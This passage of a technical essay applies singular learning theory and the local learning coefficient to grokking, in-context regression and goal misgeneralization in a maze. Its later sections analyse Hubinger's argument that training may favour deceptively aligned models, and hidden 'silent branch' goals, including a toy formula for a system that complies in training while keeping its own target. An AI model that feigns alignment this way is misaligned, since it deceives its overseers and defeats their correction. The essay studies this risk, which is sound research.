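The pull toward $w^*$ makes the estimate depend on how steep the loss is. In a direction where the loss is $\tfrac12 c w^2$, an exact calculation gives 1/2, but the estimator gives

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta c}{n\beta c + \gamma}.$$

A constraint counts almost fully if $n\beta c$ is much larger than $\gamma$, and hardly at all if $n\beta c$ is much smaller. With $n\beta = 30$, a constraint counts half when $c$ is about 0.17 if $\gamma = 5$, and when $c$ is about 0.0003 if $\gamma = 0.01$. Rescaling a parameter changes $c$ but not the exact coefficient, so the estimate also depends on the size of the weights.

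Parameters that matter only on rare inputs have a small $c$, so they may add almost nothing to the estimate even if they count fully in the exact coefficient.

Lakkapragada found a similar effect by fitting polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 points each. The estimates of the local learning coefficient were below the expected value of about half the degree, and they were lower when the inputs came from a narrower range. Lakkapragada explains this by saying that different polynomials can agree on a restricted range. Different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, but they can agree on all 500 points if the degree is at least 500. At lower degrees, a better explanation is that some coefficients barely affect the loss. If the inputs lie between $-0.5$ and 0.5, $x^{20}$ is always less than one in a million, so changing its coefficient a lot has little effect on the training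 outputs. At the new input $x = 1$, that coefficient matters as much as any other.

The estimate also depends on the settings of the random walk. If the steps are too small, the walk hardly moves and the estimate is near zero. If they are too large, the walk becomes unstable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports that estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude with $\gamma$ and the step size. It recommends keeping these settings constant when comparing networks.

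Researchers often choose an $n\beta$ smaller than $n/\log n$ because it makes the sampling walk easier to run. At $n\beta = 30$, an estimate of 60 means that the sampled networks' average loss is 2 higher than the trained network's, which may be far from the small-loss limit that defines $\lambda$.

For these reasons, comparing estimates is safer than interpreting their absolute values, but the networks being compared should also have the same architecture. In one of Lakkapragada's experiments, a wide ReLU network that memorized points on a sine-like curve had a lower estimate than a small model with the right formula built in. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model in which a random lookup table has a coefficient of 1/16 and the identity function has one of 1/2. Which function has the lower coefficient depends on how the architecture represents each one, not on which has the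 shorter description.

Lau and colleagues also compared ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, most of which reached a training loss of about zero. Networks trained with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimated coefficients and classified more test images correctly. If the loss covers only the training images, the test images are new inputs, so this compares accuracy on new inputs at nearly equal training loss. But we can't tell from this what the networks did differently, and the training settings may also have changed the size of the weights, which affects the estimate.

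### Modular addition

Researchers understand more about what networks do in modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to $p - 1$ and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. For $p = 53$, the answer to $30 + 40$ is 17. There are $53^2 = 2{,}809$ pairs, and training on 40% of them leaves about 1,690 held out. A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing their answers or by learning a rule that also gives the held-out answers. Some networks memorize first and learn the rule much later, which is called grokking.

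If the training distribution $q$ is uniform over the training pairs, memorizing and generalizing networks both have a loss near zero, and the held-out sums are new inputs. If $q$ is instead uniform over all 2,809 pairs, no sum is a new input, and a network that has memorized only the training pairs no longer has zero loss.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* tracks networks with 1,024 hidden units through training, for $p = 53$ and 100 random seeds, and estimates the local learning coefficient using only the training pairs. Training accuracy rises to nearly 100% almost at once, while accuracy on held-out sums stays low for a long time. The estimated coefficient rises to a peak, then falls as held-out accuracy improves, and keeps falling for a while after both accuracies have leveled off.

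The architecture and the training pairs stay the same throughout this experiment, and the training loss is close to zero both before and after the networks generalize. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing two solutions in the same zero-loss set. The result fits the rule-and-table model, in which the table has the higher coefficient.

In a smaller demonstration with the same software, the coefficient estimated on training data also closely followed the test loss. The theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected error on fresh data is about $\lambda / n$ doesn't cover this result. In the theorem, $\lambda$ belongs to the loss over the whole distribution, and a network that gets most held-out sums wrong isn't a zero-loss solution of that loss. The number of examples $n$ also stays fixed in the demonstration, and only the number of training steps grows.

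The size of the weights is another possible explanation. In follow-up runs of the demonstration, the overall size of the weights followed nearly the same curve as the estimated coefficient, though the two differ in other settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* compares the coefficient with the total curvature of the loss, summed over all directions. Both peak before the networks generalize and then fall, but the total curvature later rises again while the coefficient keeps falling. The coefficient therefore doesn't simply measure total curvature, but this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of weight size on the estimate.

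Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda$ from the training pairs couldn't guarantee correct answers to the held-out sums. In a ReLU network that generalizes and has spare units, one spare unit can have an incoming weight of 1 from each number in a held-out pair and a bias of $-1.5$. Its sum before the ReLU is then 0.5 on that pair and at most $-0.5$ on every other pair. Like the silent units described earlier, it adds nothing to $\lambda$, but its outgoing weights can change the answer for that pair to anything. About 1,690 such units could make every held-out answer wrong. The observed link between the coefficient and test loss therefore holds for the solutions that training tends to find, but not for all solutions.

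The networks in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* use units that square their summed input, so each unit's output on the pair $(a, b)$ has the form $(u_a + v_b)^2$. If a single unit's output is zero on a random 40% of the pairs, it is almost certainly zero on all of them.

### A task without a rule

Lakkapragada cites earlier work in which the estimates for generalizing networks grew linearly with $p$. The researchers also studied memorization by training networks on a random table of answers. The table had no pattern except that $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ had the same answer, so a network could only memorize it.

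The estimates for memorizing networks grew roughly as $p^2$ and, up to $p = 25$, were close to the number of memorized answers, apart from a constant. The estimates for generalizing networks were within a factor of two of the theoretical values and depended little on how many copies of the addition algorithm a network had learned. For the largest $p$, the networks had learned between four and seven copies, and their estimates were within about 10% of each other.

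These estimates also used training data, but the two groups of networks had learned different answers. The estimates show that a large table has a higher coefficient than a rule for a table of similar size, but they don't compare a rule and a table that fit the same training answers. Both kinds of network also gave good estimates only over a small range of $p$, because the networks could memorize a random table to near-zero loss only when $p$ was small. The two sets of experiments overlapped only between $p = 23$ and $p = 25$.

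Networks that have memorized a real addition table don't always go on to learn the rule. In Lakkapragada's experiment, only 168 of 500 networks grokked when trained on 40% of the pairs with $p = 53$. Lakkapragada estimated the local learning coefficient before and after grokking, and found only a weak relation between the change in free energy and the time grokking took.

### Formulas for the competing solutions

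*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* also derives exact coefficients for its networks of squared units. Let $H$ be the number of hidden units. To model memorization, the paper keeps the hidden weights at their random initial values and fits only the output weights. For $H$ larger than $2p - 1$ but much smaller than $p^2$, it finds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(2p - 1) \;\le\; \lambda_{\text{memorizing}} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,pH.$$

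The upper value applies here. For pairs of numbers, the outputs of up to $p^2$ random squared units are almost always linearly independent, so each of the $pH$ output weights adds its own constraint.

For the generalizing solution, the formula is

$$\lambda_{\text{generalizing}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,H(3p - 1).$$

Each unit has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. One combination of these weights is free, because doubling all the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged.

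With $p = 53$ and $H = 1{,}024$, the memorizing coefficient is 27,136 and the generalizing one is 80,896. This ordering is the opposite of the paper's account, in which grokking moves a network from a higher coefficient to a lower one. The paper allows for a generalizing solution that effectively has fewer distinct units, in which case that smaller number replaces $H$. The generalizing coefficient would be the lower one only if that number were at most 343.

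But the formulas don't describe two solutions of the same training problem. The memorizing formula leaves out the hidden weights, and including them could only raise the coefficient. Its derivation also averages over all $p^2$ pairs, so the loss includes the held-out sums and isn't zero for a network that gets them wrong.

The generalizing formula has a different problem, which becomes clear if we count constraints.

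| For $p = 53$ and 1,024 hidden units | Number |
|---|---|
| Constraints in the memorizing formula | 54,272 |
| Constraints in the generalizing formula | 161,792 |
| Squared errors in the loss over all pairs | 148,877 |
| Squared errors in the loss over the training pairs | about 59,500 |

At a zero-loss solution, the rank of the Hessian can't exceed the number of squared errors in the loss, so neither loss can impose 161,792 independent second-order constraints. The formula assumes that the loss depends on every coefficient of the network's quadratic function, but some coefficients matter only for inputs that never occur in this task, such as one that marks two different numbers as the first number at the same time. The formula therefore gives something closer to a joint coefficient that includes such inputs than to the coefficient of the training loss.

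In the paper's experiments, the final estimates grew linearly with both $p$ and $H$, as the generalizing formula predicts. The upper value of the memorizing formula, $\tfrac12 pH$, also grows linearly with both, so this result doesn't distinguish the formulas. But it shows that generalizing networks can have very different estimates, depending on their width.

### In-context linear regression

The modular addition solutions have nearly the same training loss. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied two solutions with different training losses. Their transformers read a sequence of examples $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$ and predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs. Each $x_k$ is a list of eight random numbers, and $y_k$ is a weighted sum of them plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.125. The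 eight weights, called a task, stay the same throughout a sequence of 16 examples. During training, the tasks come from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

One good method is ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the earlier examples and works for any task of this type. The other method is specialized to the $M$ training tasks. It averages them, giving more weight to those that better fit the earlier examples. It has the lowest possible training loss for any finite $M$, but does badly on tasks outside the set. The difference in training loss between the methods shrinks as $M$ grows, because a larger set covers the possible tasks more densely.

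Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each of many values of $M$, the number of tasks. The result depended on $M$.

| Training tasks $M$ | Behavior during training | Final behavior |
|---|---|---|
| below 6 | goes straight to the specialized method | specialized |
| 16 to 128 | approaches ridge regression, then turns away | specialized |
| 182 and 256 | approaches ridge regression, then partly turns away | in between |
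| 362 or more | goes to ridge regression | ridge regression |

For $M$ between 16 and 128, the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose while the networks were still improving on the training tasks. The loss on new tasks was lowest after about 2,600 steps for $M = 16$, 9,200 steps for $M = 64$ and 14,700 steps for $M = 128$.

Sequences from new tasks are not strictly new inputs, because the noise is Gaussian and any training task could therefore produce any sequence of numbers, though the probability may be extremely small. The squared distance between two random tasks averages 16, so each example from one task is typically about 64 nats less probable under the other. A sequence of 15 examples is then less probable by a factor of about $e^{960}$. Even a very large training set would contain no such sequence, so in practice new tasks resemble the rare inputs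 in the earlier linear example.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the free-energy tradeoff between loss and complexity. In their account, ridge regression comes first if it has the lower coefficient, and the specialized solution replaces it later because it has lower loss. To test this, they estimated the coefficients of the fully trained networks, using $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ throughout.

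For small $M$, the specialized networks had lower estimates than the ridge networks. Their estimates rose with $M$ and passed the ridge value at about the point where networks began to approach ridge regression before specializing. The explanation predicts this pattern. With very few tasks, the specialized solution has both a lower loss and a lower coefficient, so nothing favors ridge regression, even though it is more general.

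Above $M = 32$, however, the estimates for specialized networks stopped rising. If a network stored each task as eight independent numbers, each with its own constraint, the tasks would add $4M$ to the coefficient, or 128 for $M = 32$ and 512 for $M = 128$. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on more tasks may only approximate the specialized method. The random walks for the final networks trained on few tasks also hadn't fully settled, so those estimates are less certain.

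Carroll and colleagues also compare coefficients from different training problems, taking the ridge value from networks trained on many tasks and the specialized value from networks trained on few. The coefficient depends on the training distribution, so it may be different for a network that temporarily approximates ridge regression while training on 64 tasks. When the researchers estimated the coefficient during training, it rose sharply for some values of $M$ around when the networks moved away from ridge regression. For larger $M$ in the intermediate range, the rise was weaker or absent, possibly because other changes in the network were lowering the coefficient at the same time.

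The specialized solution fits the training data better, so $\lambda$ isn't needed to explain why it eventually replaces ridge regression. But $\lambda$ is relevant to why ridge regression comes first. Ridge regression predicts slightly worse on the training tasks for every finite $M$, so comparing the two solutions isn't an experiment at equal loss.

The same tradeoff implies that every network should eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, even if $M$ is very large. But the networks with 362 or more tasks kept behaving that way until training ended. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little training, too small a network, and a loss of flexibility late in training. The largest $M$ at which networks still specialized was slightly lower for smaller networks, so network size may play a part. Another possibility is that gradient descent doesn't trade loss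 against complexity in the way a Bayesian learner does.

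## Proxy goals and intended goals

Elliott and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient of corner-seeking and cheese-seeking networks in a simplified maze, an open 13-by-13 grid. The outer cells are walls, which leaves an 11-by-11 area for the mouse and the cheese and 14,520 possible starting arrangements. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and each extra step reduces the reward by 2% (a discount rate of 0.98).

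A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, receives a picture of the grid and assigns a probability to each of the four moves. Training makes moves more likely if they led to a reward. The cheese starts in a random cell in a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks at $\alpha = 0.6$, using settings they chose because most runs then went through three policies in turn. In those runs, the network first drifted up and left at random, regardless of what the picture showed. Then it headed for the corner, going through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

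| Policy | Mean estimate of $\lambda$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| drift up and left | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| head for the corner, taking the cheese on the way if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| go to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate jumped at each change of policy. The overall size of the weights rose smoothly, from about 70 to 77, so it doesn't explain the jumps. In the follow-up *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) also estimated each layer's coefficient separately, by changing only that layer's weights. While the mouse drifted, the last two layers had the highest estimates. When the policy began to depend on the cheese's position, the estimates for the convolutional layers, which process the picture, rose sharply and became the largest.

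These numbers don't show that the corner is a simpler goal than the cheese, because the policies earn different returns at $\alpha = 0.6$. The corner-seeking mouse moves only up and left, so it reaches randomly placed cheese in only 29% of cases, and reaches the cheese in about 58% of all episodes. The other episodes barely constrain the weights, because the mouse earns nothing in them and would still earn almost nothing after most small changes to the weights. The cheese-seeking network has to make the right moves in every episode. This alone could give it a higher coefficient, however simply it computes those moves.

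The comparison has two further problems. The corner-seeking policy depends on where the cheese is, so it isn't a pure example of the proxy goal. The free energy formula also requires the policy to be a local minimum of the regret, and it may not be one. If the cheese is directly below the mouse, even a small probability of moving down would increase the return.

### Estimates with the cheese always in the corner

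At $\alpha = 0$ the cheese is always in the corner and both goals lead to zero regret, so any difference in $\lambda$ must come from how the networks compute their moves. In an appendix, Elliott and colleagues report estimates of $\lambda$ for networks trained at other values of $\alpha$, using only episodes with the cheese in the corner.

The switch from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking was often still visible, as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope. But the estimates varied much more than before, both between networks and within each phase of training. Elliott and colleagues give no averages for the two policies at $\alpha = 0$, so we don't know which has the higher coefficient when both succeed. The follow-up doesn't answer this either, since its main experiments use networks trained at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.6 and 1.

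If a network learned to seek the cheese by adding weights that act only when the cheese is outside the corner, those weights would have no effect at $\alpha = 0$, and the coefficient would stay the same. The spikes therefore suggest that learning the new goal also changed how the network computes its moves in the corner mazes. But a spike may be temporary, and the estimates are noisy, so this is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

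The clearest evidence that implementation affects the estimated coefficient comes from networks that had already learned to seek the cheese. Their policy hardly changed after that, but the estimate kept falling. Across ten runs, Elliott and colleagues found a rank correlation of $-0.99$ between the estimate and the training step during this phase. They suggest that training gradually simplifies how the network represents a fixed policy.

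Another possible explanation is that the move probabilities became more extreme. Growing weights can bring the probability of a wrong move closer to zero, though never exactly to zero. Small changes to the weights then affect the moves less, which may lower the estimate even if the network's method stays the same.

### When training produces the proxy goal

Networks that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained in mazes with the cheese always in the corner also kept going to the corner after the cheese moved. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reported the same behavior earlier, suggests a bias toward simplicity as the main explanation. A lower local learning coefficient for corner-seeking would fit that explanation, but these experiments did not measure it.

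Including a few mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one training maze in 10,000 distinguishes the two goals. A corner-seeking policy is optimal in all the others and loses at most 1 in this one, so its average return is within 0.0001 of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that a training method which accepts any policy within such a margin may return one that pursues the proxy goal. If most mazes in deployment distinguish the goals, that policy can do badly there. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is, which depends on which near-optimal policies the training method tends to produce.

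Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the training mazes to maximize the policy's regret. An optimal policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the best possible has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, however common each type of maze is in deployment. In their experiments, policies trained with methods based on this idea pursued the wrong goal less often than policies trained the standard way, but still sometimes did. The approach also requires the designers to be able to produce mazes that distinguish the goals and to give the right reward in those mazes.

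Small changes to the training mazes can also affect whether a network learns the intended goal. Elliott and colleagues removed about 20 of the 14,520 starting arrangements at $\alpha = 0.6$. In these, the cheese was next to the corner and the mouse was on the adjoining wall, so the up-and-left policy just missed the cheese. The share of networks that learned to seek the cheese by the end of training fell from 91% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image arrangements at the opposite corner left the share at 89%. An optimal policy has to do almost the same thing with or without the removed arrangements, so a difference in $\lambda$ between the final policies probably doesn't explain the drop to 67%. Removing the arrangements probably made it harder for gradient descent to get from the up-and-left policy to the cheese-seeking one.

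### One planner, two targets

Suppose that corner-seeking and cheese-seeking networks have the same planner, which moves the mouse toward a target position $t$, and differ only in how they set the target. Let $p$ be the position of the corner, $z$ the position of the cheese and $m$ the position of the mouse, all measured from the center of the grid. The target is

$$t = c + \max(0, g)\,(a z + b m).$$

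Here $c$ is a fixed position stored in the network, and the expression in brackets is the output of a cheese detector. The number $b$ measures how strongly the detector wrongly responds to the mouse, and the gate $g$ switches the detector on or off. In training the cheese is always in the corner, so $z = p$. For simplicity, we take the loss to be the average squared distance between $t$ and $p$, and we leave out the planner's own weights.

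| Solution | Settings | Target for cheese at $z$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, detector off | $g = -1,\ c = p$ | $p$ | 1 |
| Corner, detector on | $g = 1,\ a = b = 0,\ c = p$ | $p$ | 3/2 |
| Cheese | $g = 1,\ a = 1,\ b = 0,\ c = 0$ | $z$ | 3/2 |
| Halfway between | $g = 1,\ a = 1/2,\ b = 0,\ c = p/2$ | $(p + z)/2$ | 3/2 |

When the detector is off, the training loss constrains only the two coordinates of $c$, so $\lambda = 1$. When it is on, $b$ must also be zero, because otherwise the target would move with the mouse. This third constraint raises $\lambda$ to $3/2$. After 10,000 examples, the difference of $1/2$ favors the network without a working detector by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/2} = 100$, ignoring constants.

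A corner-seeking network whose detector is on has no such advantage. It has the same coefficient as the cheese-seeking network, and a path of zero-loss solutions connects the two. Along this path, $a$ rises from 0 to 1 while $c$ shrinks to compensate.

Adding mazes with displaced cheese raises the cheese-seeking network's coefficient from 3/2 to 2 (the joint coefficient), because $a$ and $c$ can no longer compensate for each other. The corner-seeking network with its detector off keeps a coefficient of 1, and it ignores displaced cheese as a by-product of training. The cheese-seeking network could gradually lose its goal without increasing the training loss.

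The result also depends on how the detector works. Suppose it stores a separate pair of coordinates for each of the 121 cells where cheese might be. Training uses only the pair for the corner and leaves the other 120 free. Only the sum of that pair and $c$ matters, so $\lambda = 1$ for both goals, even though the cheese-seeking network stores 240 more correct numbers. A convolutional detector instead uses the same filters in every cell, so the training mazes constrain the weights that would also find cheese elsewhere.

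The intended goal may have a lower local learning coefficient $\lambda$ than the proxy goal. If the training mazes vary in size, the corner's position varies too, and a corner-seeking network must use the walls to find it. In the grid of Elliott and colleagues, the cheese has its own image channel, which may make it easier to find than a corner where two walls meet. A proxy goal therefore has a lower $\lambda$ only if the training inputs impose fewer constraints on the weights that identify its target.

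### A second goal in a silent branch

Now suppose the network contains a switch that turns on only when the cheese is outside the corner and changes the target to the bottom-right corner. The switch stays off by a clear margin in every training maze. Like the silent units, the branch it controls adds nothing to $\lambda$, so the coefficient doesn't favor or disfavor the second goal.

The prior still makes some second goals more likely than others. If the branch uses the existing planner, it only has to specify a target. With a uniform prior over the 121 cells, each target has a probability of 1/121, a penalty of 4.8 nats regardless of the number of examples. A branch with its own planner would need suitable values for many weights. Few random settings would provide them, and gradient descent can't improve the planner while the branch is inactive. A second goal that needs its own planner would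 more plausibly come from earlier training on inputs that activated the branch.

Real networks may contain a looser kind of branch. Elliott and colleagues measured how the estimated coefficient of each layer responds when a starting arrangement becomes more common in training. When networks had just learned to seek the cheese, the arrangements fell into two groups. In the first, the mouse started below the cheese, to its right, or both, so heading for the corner would have led it to the cheese. In the second, the mouse started in any other direction from the cheese. The researchers suggest that the networks handled the first group with a simpler subroutine.

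At a policy with zero regret, the exact coefficient doesn't depend on how often each arrangement occurs, so the two groups of directions must reflect how steeply the regret rises rather than the exact coefficient. In a separate test, the researchers changed the network's internal activations as if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse, and measured how large a change it took to stop the network from preferring a move toward the cheese. In networks trained at $\alpha = 0.5$, directions in the first group generally required larger changes.

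It is less clear that this subroutine is left over from corner-seeking. Some networks went directly from drifting to cheese-seeking, and the difference in this test was larger for them (0.19, against 0.11 for networks that had first sought the corner). Whatever their origin, the branches for both groups of directions act on training inputs at $\alpha = 0.5$, so both can add to $\lambda$. At $\alpha = 0$ the mouse always starts below the cheese, to its right, or both, so a fully separate branch for the other directions would add nothing to $\lambda$.

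### Reasoning about whether to comply

A more capable system might have a goal of its own and work out, in every training episode, that it should do what its designers want for now. Unlike a silent branch, this reasoning takes place on training inputs. Without it, the system might pursue its own goal during training and lose reward. The reasoning can therefore affect $\lambda$, but only if small changes to the weights involved raise the loss.

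Let $t_D$ be the target the designers want and $q$ the system's own target. Suppose the system uses

$$t = h(s)\,t_D + (1 - h(s))\,q,$$

where $s$ is the strength of its reasons to comply. The function $h$ is 0 for negative $s$, rises to 1 at $s = 1$ and stays there. If $s = 2$ in every training maze, small changes to $s$ or $q$ have no effect on the target. The weights that compute $s$ and $q$ then add nothing to $\lambda$, even though the system uses them in every episode and a large change to $s$ would send the mouse to $q$.

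Working out what the designers want differs from deciding to comply, because small errors in $t_D$ immediately produce small errors in the target. Any weights used to work it out can therefore add to $\lambda$. But a system that sincerely pursues the designers' goal also needs to represent that goal, so how the two systems compare in $\lambda$ depends mainly on how each gets $t_D$, and much less on the decision to comply.

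### The simplicity argument about deceptive alignment

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training may favor deceptively aligned models, which perform well in training because they are trying to appear aligned for the sake of some other goal. Hubinger assumes that the training situations are varied enough to rule out simple proxies. For example, an agent that goes right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level would fail once the designers moved the coin. Under this assumption, every remaining model understands what the designers want.

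Hubinger compares three kinds of model that behave identically in training. An internally aligned model has the designers' goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal, such as an instruction to find out what certain people want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal and works out that pursuing the designers' goal for now will serve its own.

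In the argument from simplicity, each model consists of a world model, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. The task is equally hard for all three models, so they need roughly the same world model and procedure, and the difference in complexity comes from the goal. The internally aligned model must specify the designers' entire goal, and the corrigibly aligned model must specify a pointer to that goal that is right in every training situation. The deceptively aligned model can have any simple long-term goal. As the designers' goal becomes more complicated, the first two models become more complex, but the third doesn't.

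A deceptive model must represent the designers' goal in order to comply with it, but Hubinger argues that this representation can be in the activations, which the model computes afresh each time, rather than in the weights. The model therefore needs more computation but not a longer specification. Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast computation would count against the deceptive model, but doubts that such a preference is strong in competitive training methods.

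The argument partly carries over to $\lambda$. Suppose that many different long-term goals all lead to full compliance in training. The weights that specify the deceptive model's goal can then vary freely and add nothing to $\lambda$, like $q$ in the formula above. The weights that specify an internally aligned model's goal must stay near particular values. If this imposes 50 constraints, and the deceptive model needs 20 to work out the designers' goal, beyond those the two models share, then the deceptive model's coefficient is lower by 15. This gives it an advantage of about 138 nats after 10,000 examples. If the numbers are swapped, the internally aligned model has the same advantage. Nobody has measured either number in a real system.

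The comparison with a corrigibly aligned model is closer. Both models use their knowledge of the world to work out what to do in training. Hubinger argues that the deceptive model has the easier task because it can use general reasoning to find whatever earns reward, whereas the corrigible model needs its own exact pointer. But "whatever earns reward" is also a pointer, and the reasoning that follows it must give the right answer in every training situation. If the two pointers impose equally many constraints, the deceptive model has no advantage in $\lambda$. It may still have an advantage because many different goals would serve equally well, but that advantage doesn't grow with the number of training examples.

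Assuming a shared world model and procedure is also less safe for $\lambda$ than for description length, because two models may contain the same reasoning machinery but use it differently on the training inputs. If an aligned model plans only a few steps ahead in training, the parts that handle long-term plans may be free to vary. A deceptive model relies on those parts in every episode, so more of the same weights may have to stay near particular values. The extra computation itself has less effect. Reusing the same weights for more steps can make the loss steeper without changing $\lambda$, though extra steps in separate layers may add new constraints.

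The argument also depends on varied training. The details of the designers' goal raise an internally aligned model's $\lambda$ only if they affect its answers in training. In the narrow corner maze, a cheese-seeking network with a separate entry for each cell had 240 extra numbers to specify, and none of them raised $\lambda$. Adding situations to rule out proxy goals places more constraints on a model that stores the intended goal directly.

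The case is different for a model that actually pursues the designers' goal until a silent branch activates another one. The branch makes the model's description longer, so a preference for short descriptions would count against it, but it leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. A low coefficient therefore gives no protection against this kind of model, though it doesn't make training favor one either.

### Murfet's objection

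Murfet told Filan that arguments like those of Hubinger and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have a gap, because they apply what is known about short descriptions to networks trained by gradient descent. Murfet said that what the Bayesian posterior favors is "not even like description length", since it may give more weight to a longer solution that tolerates errors. Counting the bits in each model's goal could therefore rank the models incorrectly. Murfet added that neither Hubinger nor Christiano would call the argument ironclad.

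The strongest reply is that Hubinger's argument depends on the deceptive model having more freedom in its weights than the aligned ones, not on description length, and $\lambda$ measures that freedom. Hubinger's first version counts the models of each kind, and there are more deceptive ones because their goals can be almost anything. In the interview, Murfet also grants that when the loss is locally a sum of squares, there is a rigorous link between $\lambda$ and the number of variables one must specify. Murfet allows that the worry about deceptive models may still be justified.

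This reply answers the objection to description length, but it does not show that the deceptive model has an advantage. Showing that would require counting the constraints on each model's goal and reasoning, including any effect of error tolerance. Hubinger does not expect real models to divide neatly into a world model, a procedure and a goal, and the lack of a clear division would make the counting harder.

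Hubinger says the size of the gap is unknown and matters a great deal. A gap of 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. If the gap comes from $\lambda$, it also grows with the amount of data. A difference of 1 in the coefficient adds about 13 bits after 10,000 examples and 20 bits after a million.

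## How much the coefficient weighs in what training selects

Each extra constraint adds $\tfrac12 \log n$ to a solution's free energy, which is 6.9 nats at $n = 10^6$ training examples. Other contributions don't grow with $n$. Suppose a parameter has no effect on the training loss, but a network behaves in a certain way on new inputs only if that parameter lies in a particular 1% of its prior range. Under a uniform prior, the parameter lies in that range with probability 1/100, so requiring this behavior adds $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, whatever $n$ is.

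| Cost in nats | $n = 10^4$ | $n = 10^6$ | $n = 10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint from the training loss | 4.6 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| One free parameter fixed to 1% of its range | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 free parameters, each fixed to 1% | 4,605 | 4,605 | 4,605 |

The last row could describe the silent block of weights that makes the mouse run in circles. The block adds nothing to $\lambda$, but a random setting of its weights would almost never produce this behavior. At a million examples, a difference in $\lambda$ would have to be about 333, or 667 constraints, to have as large an effect as that improbability.

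A specific, elaborate behavior on new inputs can be very improbable without affecting the learning coefficient. This partly supports the claim that training disfavors complicated behavior on those inputs, but the prior penalizes behavior for being specific, not for being complicated. In the linear model $a x_1 + b x_2$ with a uniform prior, $b$ is as likely to be within 0.01 of 0.7 as within 0.01 of zero, so ignoring $x_2$ is as improbable as any other exact response to it. If most settings of a silent block make the mouse do something odd, then odd behavior is likely, even though each particular odd behavior is improbable.

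The joint coefficient gives the same fixed penalty in another form. A single free parameter has an extra complexity of 1/2. Keeping its error within 1% of its range means a squared error of about 1/10,000, which gives a penalty of $\tfrac12 \log 10{,}000 = 4.6$ nats. This penalty would grow with $n$ only if the required precision did too.

In theory, any difference in $\lambda$ eventually outweighs any fixed penalty, but the amount of data required can be enormous. One constraint outweighs a fixed penalty of 100 nats only after about $10^{87}$ examples, whereas 50 constraints outweigh it after 55 examples. Elliott and colleagues likewise note that the prior affects the free energy only through terms of constant order, which can still matter a lot when $n$ is small.

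### When the simpler solution fits slightly worse

If a simpler solution has a higher loss, the amount of data determines which solution the posterior prefers. Let $\delta G$ be the simpler solution's excess loss per example and $\delta\lambda$ the amount by which its coefficient is lower. By the free energy formula, the posterior prefers the simpler solution while

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

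Suppose one training maze in 10,000 has the cheese outside the corner. In such a maze, the corner-seeking network gives the right move a probability of 0.7%, which adds 5 nats to its loss there, so $\delta G = 0.0005$. Suppose also that the cheese-seeking network has 20 more constraints, so $\delta\lambda = 10$. The ratio $\delta\lambda/\delta G$ is then 20,000, and the critical sample size is about 248,000.

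| Examples | Cost of the corner-seeker's errors | Cost of the cheese-seeker's extra constraints | Preferred network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 92 | corner, by 87 nats |
| 100,000 | 50 | 115 | corner, by 65 nats |
| 248,000 | 124 | 124 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 138 | cheese, by 362 nats |

The amount of fixed specification each network needs can move this point a long way. If the cheese-seeking network needs an extra 50 nats, the switch comes at about 356,000 examples. If the corner-seeking network needs an extra 100 nats instead, it never has the higher posterior probability, because its advantage without them peaks at 89 nats. Elliott and colleagues note more generally that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a transition.

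The formula may also overstate how long the simpler solution lasts. It adds the full $\tfrac12\log n$ for each of the 20 constraints. If the constraints apply only in the rare mazes, each adds about $\tfrac12 \log(1 + n/10{,}000)$, as in the earlier example of rare inputs, and the switch comes at about 25,000 examples, after only two or three mazes with displaced cheese. The timing of the switch therefore depends on whether the intended solution's additional constraints apply in every maze or only in the ones that distinguish the goals.

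For agents that learn from rewards, the critical sample size also depends on the scale of the reward, which is arbitrary, whereas log loss has natural units. In the grid of Elliott and colleagues, the estimated coefficients of the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies differ by about 203 and their average returns by roughly 0.37, which would put the switch at about 4,600 episodes. Multiplying every reward by 10 would move it to about 310 without changing which policies are best. The theorem needs an additional condition on the variance of the regret estimates at a local minimum that isn't the global one, and the simpler policy is at such a minimum.

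### The argument for a simple misaligned solution

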